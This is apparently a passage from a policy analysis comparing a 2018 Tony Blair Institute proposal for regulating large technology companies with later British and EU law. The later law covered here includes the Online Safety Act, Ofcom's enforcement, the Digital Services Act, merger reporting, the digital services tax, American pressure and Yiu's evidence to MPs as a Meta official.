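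The Trust believed that ministers could answer much of the free-speech criticism by explaining that the duty applied to systems. That seems partly right, because a rule requiring a company to test its recommendation software before launch threatens speech much less than a rule requiring it to delete insults within a day. But the company still has to know what it is testing for, and if that includes lawful speech, part of the criticism still applies.

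These critics were writing about the government's plan, not Yiu's, but their argument also applies to his. "Values and responsibilities" are at least as vague as a duty of care, and companies would fear exclusion from a market. However, Yiu's regulator would presume good faith and punish only recklessness or negligence, so companies would have less reason to delete everything doubtful.

### The Institute's position in 2020

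In February 2020 the government published its first response to the consultation, saying it would not require companies to remove individual pieces of lawful content and that it favoured Ofcom as the regulator. Two weeks later, the Tony Blair Institute's *Online harms* (2020) welcomed the plan as a "proportionate procedural approach" and credited Woods and Perrin with the duty of care.

The Institute called Ofcom "the obvious choice", citing its independence, its research staff and the courts' oversight of its decisions, but said it was well suited only "for now". The Institute thought that in the longer term, privacy and the design of services might be more closely related to online harm than post and radio spectrum, which Ofcom also regulates, and that Ofcom could become a single point of failure. This left open the possibility of the different kind of regulator Yiu hoped for, while accepting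 that Britain was not about to create one. The Institute also quoted at length his 2018 passage on cooperation between America and Europe.

The Institute responded to concerns about free speech by arguing that platforms already restrict what people say. It said that regulating their procedures would make them more accountable for those restrictions, and would be a "poor model" for an authoritarian government that wanted to censor particular opinions. This is a good reply to the claim that the plan amounted to state censorship. It is a weaker reply to the worry that cautious companies would remove too much, and the Institute made that worry harder to dismiss by asking for "regulatory teeth" against all harmful content, including lawful content.

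The Institute mainly asked for powers to investigate how platforms rank, promote and demote material, and for incentives to design platforms better. Its examples of helpful design changes included Instagram's experiment with removing likes and Twitter's tool for hiding replies. It wanted Ofcom to assess "platform health" by looking at a company's policies, whether its processes worked, and what resulted. Checking policies and processes fits procedural regulation well, but assessing results is harder to fit, because an official who measures whether a public debate is healthy has to form some view of what people are saying in it.

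In July the Tony Blair Institute's *Online Harms* (2020), a paper on auditing, compared four ways a regulator could find out what was going on inside a company.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An inspectorate, like Ofsted for schools | Close scrutiny and public reports | Costly for everyone and highly interventionist |
| Information powers like those Ofcom has over telecoms | Broad, established powers with clear enforcement | Tied to particular investigations, so no continuous scrutiny |
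| Independent audit | Continuous assurance for the regulator and public | Conflicts of interest between auditor and company |
| Transparency reports and self-assessment | Low burden | No independent check |

It chose to have companies submit annual independent audits of their transparency reports and the procedures behind them. Ofcom would register the auditors, set their standards, and keep the power to investigate and punish a company that failed. The Institute now thought it "optimistic" to expect a regulator to recruit enough technical staff to scrutinise these companies properly. Yiu had made recruiting such people a condition of the whole scheme in 2018, so this was a considerable retreat, though probably a realistic one.

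The Institute conceded that financial auditors struggle to reconcile their duties with their commercial interests and those of their clients' managers. It proposed that Ofcom should monitor audit prices and check whether firms were subsidising audits from other work. These checks might eventually expose a bad auditor, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to go easy on the company. Ofcom could remove much of the problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company. The paper's example of a critical audit was a review of Facebook's civil rights record, which Facebook had commissioned. The reviewers found that the company had moved too slowly and devoted too few resources to the problem. So auditors paid by the company can be frank, but no regulator could compel Facebook to act on their findings.

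### The disagreements that remained

The choice between a new regulator and an existing one depends on how much the regulator has to do. Woods and colleagues argued that a new body would need years to earn a reputation, while Ofcom already dealt with some of the world's biggest media groups. The Carnegie UK Trust wanted Ofcom to start work in shadow form before Parliament had legislated. It cited the precedent of fertility treatment, where professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985 and a statutory one took over in 1991. The case for Ofcom is strong for online safety but much weaker for Yiu's full programme, because experience with broadcasters does not prepare a regulator to block mergers or reallocate corporate profits.

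A similar split arose over whether to cover only the largest companies. The government reported that the terrorist group Daesh had used more than 100 platforms in 2018, including small and permissive ones. A regulator that covered only the largest companies would miss the small platforms and might drive more users to them. Yiu's worry that small firms cannot afford compliance was also reasonable. Perrin and Woods (2018), in *Which social media services should be regulated for harm reduction?*, had already suggested that every qualifying platform should owe the duty, but that the largest or most harmful should have to do more to meet it. That is better than a size threshold for preventing harm, though a threshold makes more sense for controlling market power, since small companies have little of it.

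Almost everyone in this debate said they preferred regulating processes to regulating content. A 2017 German law instead required platforms with more than 2 million registered users to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Such deadlines are easy to enforce, but they encourage platforms to decide quickly rather than carefully. Regulating processes still requires some judgement about content, though. To check whether a company handles threats well, an auditor has to sample the messages that users reported and decide which were threats.

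The proposals differed on who should define harm. Under the White Paper, ministers wrote the first list of harms, the regulator would write the codes, and the Home Secretary would approve those on terrorism and child abuse. The Carnegie group wanted Parliament to give the regulator a non-exhaustive list of harms to focus on, and ministers to stay out of the codes. The free-speech objection is stricter, and implies that if Parliament wants companies to suppress a kind of speech, it should first make that speech illegal. Yiu wanted governments to settle the values in a long public consultation before the regulator opened. This would give citizens more of a say than a minister's list, but it would probably produce principles broad enough for everyone to accept, and the regulator's staff would still have to decide whether a particular feature had breached them.

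## What later laws show about the proposals

Parliament settled the argument over the regulator in October 2023, when it passed the Online Safety Act and gave the job to Ofcom. That law and later ones in Britain and Europe put into practice several of the choices Yiu discussed, though they did not come from his report.

### Who is in scope, and who came first

The Act splits the White Paper's single duty of care into many separate duties. Companies must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some lawful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. The Act covers search engines, pornography sites, and services of any size on which users share material with one another. Ofcom has estimated the total at more than 100,000 services.

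The largest services have extra duties. According to Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, a social network falls into Category 1, the top tier, if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million of them a month in Britain. The threshold drops to 7 million if users can also share one another's posts. Ofcom put Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Quora and Pinterest in this category. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* lists Airbnb, Discord and Strava in another tier, for services with direct messaging and more than 3 million British users. These tiers are close to the graduated duty that Perrin and Woods suggested in 2018. They do not depend on revenue or market value, which were two of Yiu's three tests.

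The Online Safety Act's timetable supports Yiu's advice to start with a few large companies. The illegal-content duties applied to services of every size from March 2025, but Ofcom did not publish draft rules on protecting journalism and other extra duties for Category 1 services until July 2026 (SCL, *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act*, 2026). Walsh (2026), a member of the Carnegie group, expected the full regime to take until 2028, five years after the Act passed. Some volunteers gave up running small sites. The Hamster Forum, a discussion site for pet owners, closed in March 2025 because its owners felt unable to comply. One closure is little evidence of the total burden on small sites, but Yiu's threshold would have exempted all of them.

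In November 2022, the government dropped the most disputed part of its plan, the duties on lawful content that might harm adults. Category 1 companies must instead give adults tools to filter some of that content, and must apply their own terms of service consistently. The duty to apply terms consistently is the closest match in the Act to Yiu's scheme, but a company that finds a rule hard to enforce can delete it.

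### Fines, payment and age checks

Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services by the end of 2025, according to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*. Its early fines were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for lacking robust age checks and £50,000 for ignoring requests for information (Ofcom, 2025). In February 2026 it fined another pornography company £1.35 million, the highest fine for missing age checks up to that date (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*).

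Collecting the fines has been much harder. In October 2026 Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early targets were small overseas services, and some had deliberately set up in places where company registers reveal little about owners.

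Yiu worried that some companies were too rich to be deterred by fines, whereas Ofcom has mostly dealt with companies it cannot force to pay. Barring a company from a market, as he suggested, would address both problems. Ofcom can already ask a court to block a service or cut off its income, but only while the service is breaking its duties. A site that ignores its fine can avoid such an order by blocking British visitors, and could later reopen to them. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek an order for non-payment alone, and having court orders extend automatically to copies of a blocked site. It is hard to predict from these figures how Facebook or Google would respond to a fine, because large companies have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize.

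Age checks have had a more visible effect. By the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks and another 7 had blocked British users, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026). Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reported that several sites dedicated to harmful material had blocked British users or added checks without a formal case, after the regulator's supervision staff contacted them. This is roughly the working relationship Yiu hoped for, but it depended on a specific rule, and anyone can check whether a site complies by visiting it.

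The broader duties, which resemble Yiu's more closely, have produced fewer clear results. Howse (2026), in *UK’s Ofcom faces info demand; Children’s Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA*, reported that Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, told the Lords that children thought the Act had made "no difference" to their experience online. She thought the regime had concentrated on harmful content and neglected the design of platforms. Walsh made the same complaint, and called Ofcom's approach to risk assessments and codes narrow and cautious. Ofcom had also refused de Souza's request to see the companies' assessments of risks to children. Yiu wanted companies to justify their decisions to the regulator and their shareholders, but outsiders who cannot read those justifications cannot judge whether the regulator is accepting poor ones.

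Ofcom has since turned to bigger companies. According to GRC Report, it had investigated more than 100 services in 18 months, including X (formerly Twitter). It opened a case against Pornhub's owner in September (Ofcom, 2026), and in October it received X's first quarterly report on how the company handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). Regular reports from a large company about its own procedures are much closer to what Yiu had in mind than fines on obscure websites.

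### AI chatbots and a law about posts

Yiu argued that detailed rules date quickly when technology changes, and AI chatbots have been a direct test of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Bill. The Act's main duties still apply to services where users share material with each other and services that search several websites. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with it, it does not search multiple sites, and it cannot generate pornography.

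One odd result is that ChatGPT's search function is on Ofcom's register but the underlying chatbot is not. Another involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users created sexualised fake images of women and children with it, Ofcom investigated X, where people shared the images, but decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argued that ministers who called this a "loophole" understated the problem, because the gap follows from the basic structure of the Act.

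Ministers moved fairly fast once the scandal broke. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to make all chatbot providers obey the Act's illegal-content duties, DW reported, and the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. The new law gave ministers a power to make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but did not itself impose the duties. Companies therefore had to wait for the regulations to learn what they must do. By November eight in ten British children were using chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

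This is good evidence for Yiu, though for a slightly different claim than the one he made. The law's definition of who it covered went out of date, rather than any rule about what companies must do. Woods and Perrin's broad duty of care might have covered chatbots if Parliament had not tied it to posts and searches. Yiu's size tests would have covered OpenAI, and xAI because of its market value, without a new law, but they would have missed a small company selling an AI companion to teenagers. Companies that met the tests would have had only a general obligation to consider the public interest, which is weaker than a ban on illegal images.

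Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that adding chatbots to the Act would probably require tailored rules, which would further complicate a law that was already too prescriptive. Ministers have kept adding requirements anyway. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act gives companies 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent. In June the government also announced restrictions on social media for under-16s, due to start in spring 2027.

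In one case the government first tried something like Yiu's approach. In June 2026 it gave technology companies three months to propose ways of stopping children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices, and left the engineering to them. Apple and Google offered changes to their operating systems. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons in September that these were a step in the right direction but too small, and promised legislation, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She was "not prepared to give them the benefit of the doubt", and so rejected almost exactly the presumption of good faith that Yiu recommended. But the government would reconsider the law if the companies solved the problem first. Threatening companies with a specific rule may achieve more than appealing to their values in general terms.

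### Audits and archives in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, is a better test of Yiu's ideas about transparency. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Yiu's threshold was 50 million users worldwide. Companies above the EU threshold must pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

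The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The law limits the other work that auditors may do for the company, but the company still chooses and pays them, so the conflict of interest that the Tony Blair Institute worried about in 2020 remains. Auditors also lack a settled standard for the vaguest duties. They can easily test whether an advertising archive exists and works, but testing whether a company has done enough about risks to public debate is much harder. The Commission's audit rules let auditors use benchmarks supplied by the company, which is practical but makes a harsh verdict less likely.

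The Commission did not rely on the audits for its first fine under the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue verification badges, keeping a defective advertising archive, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had provisionally set out these objections in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. Annual audits may still catch problems that officials have no time to look for, but this case supports giving the regulator its own investigators and technical staff, as Yiu wanted in 2018.

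The EU went further than Yiu on advertising. Its public archives must include commercial adverts as well as political ones, and must show who paid for each advert, the main criteria for choosing its audience, and how many people saw it. A woman who suspects that an employer showed a job advert only to men can look it up, which Yiu's individual archives would not have allowed. Researchers have had more trouble getting data. The Act entitles them to public data, and to unpublished data if a national regulator approves their project, but the rules for access to unpublished data took effect only in October 2025. The same month, the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. Yiu was right that large services would not open up without compulsion, but a legal right to data has not made them do so promptly.

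### Buying start-ups

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is much milder on acquisitions than Yiu's proposal. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate companies with very large revenue and lasting market power in a digital activity. A designated company must report certain deals worth £25 million or more to the CMA, then wait five working days before completing them. The CMA designated Google for search in October 2025, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms later that month.

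Parliament accepted Yiu's point that regulators should hear early about large technology companies' plans to buy promising rivals, but it left the burden of proof with the regulator. If Google wanted to buy a British rival for £40 million, the 2024 Act would require it to report the deal. To stop the purchase, the CMA would have to investigate and show that competition would probably suffer. Under Yiu's presumption, Google would have to show a compelling public benefit. If the price were £20 million, Google would not have to report the deal under the Act's reporting rule.

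Facebook's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images, suggests that Yiu was right about the problems with acting late. Facebook bought Giphy in 2020 for a reported $400 million. The CMA ordered Facebook to sell it, Facebook appealed, and Shutterstock finally bought it in 2023 for $53 million. The case supports early notice of purchases more clearly than a presumption against all of them.

In January 2025, ministers who wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The appointment only partly fits Yiu's proposals, because he wanted regulators to recruit from technology companies but also to be free from political interference.

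### Taxing revenue instead of profit

Britain's Digital Services Tax has applied since April 2020. It takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, after the first £25 million, and raised about £800 million in 2024–25. Like Yiu's formula, it depends on where users are, but it is based on the revenue they generate rather than how many there are. Yiu wanted to avoid taxing revenue. The law partly addresses this problem by letting companies with low margins choose another calculation, under which a loss-making service pays nothing. The tax shows that a single country can collect tax based on where users are. It does not show whether governments could agree on how to share a company's worldwide profits, which is the harder part of Yiu's plan.

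In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a deal negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would have reallocated a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above a 10% margin to the countries where they had their markets. For a company with revenue of £30 billion and profits of £6 billion, that would have been £750 million. Yiu's proposal would have divided the whole £6 billion. Even the smaller OECD plan stalled when governments missed their 2024 deadline for signing the treaty. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, whose consent Yiu's stopgap also needed.

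### American pressure

Trump then attacked the European and British rules themselves. In February 2025 he ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed American technology companies, and to examine whether British and EU policies undermined free speech. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June to restart trade talks. Britain kept its own tax, but in December the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, and the tax was reportedly among its complaints. After the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Walsh noted in March 2026 that the "geopolitical context" was affecting Britain's appetite for new legislation, although Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act the following month.

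Yiu assumed that America and Europe shared enough values to recognise each other's rulings. That has proved badly wrong, at least for online speech. The American forum 4chan refused to pay Ofcom's fine and sued Ofcom in an American court in 2025. There is also a practical problem. Griffiths told the Lords that Ofcom's ability to collect a debt abroad can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment.

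As a fallback, Yiu suggested that Britain might write rules that companies would adopt worldwide. Seven leading pornography services instead blocked British users, and others can add age checks for British visitors alone. Apple's and Google's changes to their operating systems are a more promising case, because a feature built for one country is easy to switch on in another.

### Yiu at Meta

Yiu stayed at the Institute for some years after the report and kept to its main theme. During the pandemic, he and Blair wrote in *The new progressive agenda* that twentieth-century institutions were "fundamentally mismatched" to the challenges of the twenty-first. By February 2025 Yiu was Meta's director of public policy for Northern Europe, and he gave evidence in that role to a parliamentary inquiry into the riots of summer 2024, which had followed false claims online about a murder suspect in Southport.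 The transcript is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).

Much of what Yiu said matched the report. He told MPs that "what matters is having the right systems and processes in place", with an independent regulator to hold companies to account. He said Meta expected to comply with the Online Safety Act. He also defended end-to-end encryption, as he had in 2018, after an MP said the National Crime Agency expected it to cut Meta's reports of child abuse by 80%.

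His answers to the committee differed from the 2018 report on how companies use their freedom. In 2018 he had hoped that news feeds would give more weight to "material supported by facts and analysis". Meta was now replacing independent fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, and he told the committee that this would work at a larger scale and earn more trust. MPs also pressed him about leaked guidance that allowed demeaning statements about migrants, Jews and transgender people. He replied that Meta had received feedback that it was suppressing mainstream debate too aggressively. The report had asked companies to consult widely on such rules, but he did not describe any consultation. He was speaking for his employer, so his answers are better evidence of Meta's position than of a change in his own views.

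When asked whether Meta was marking its own homework, Yiu said that Meta had its transparency reports independently audited. As an example, he said that terrorist content made up 0.05% of what people see on its platforms. At that rate, someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see one terrorist post about every ten days. An audit can confirm the figure, but Meta writes the definition of terrorist content used to calculate it. When an MP asked how the Online Safety Act would have changed events before the riots, Yiu said that the Act was about good systems and processes, and that Meta already had them in place.
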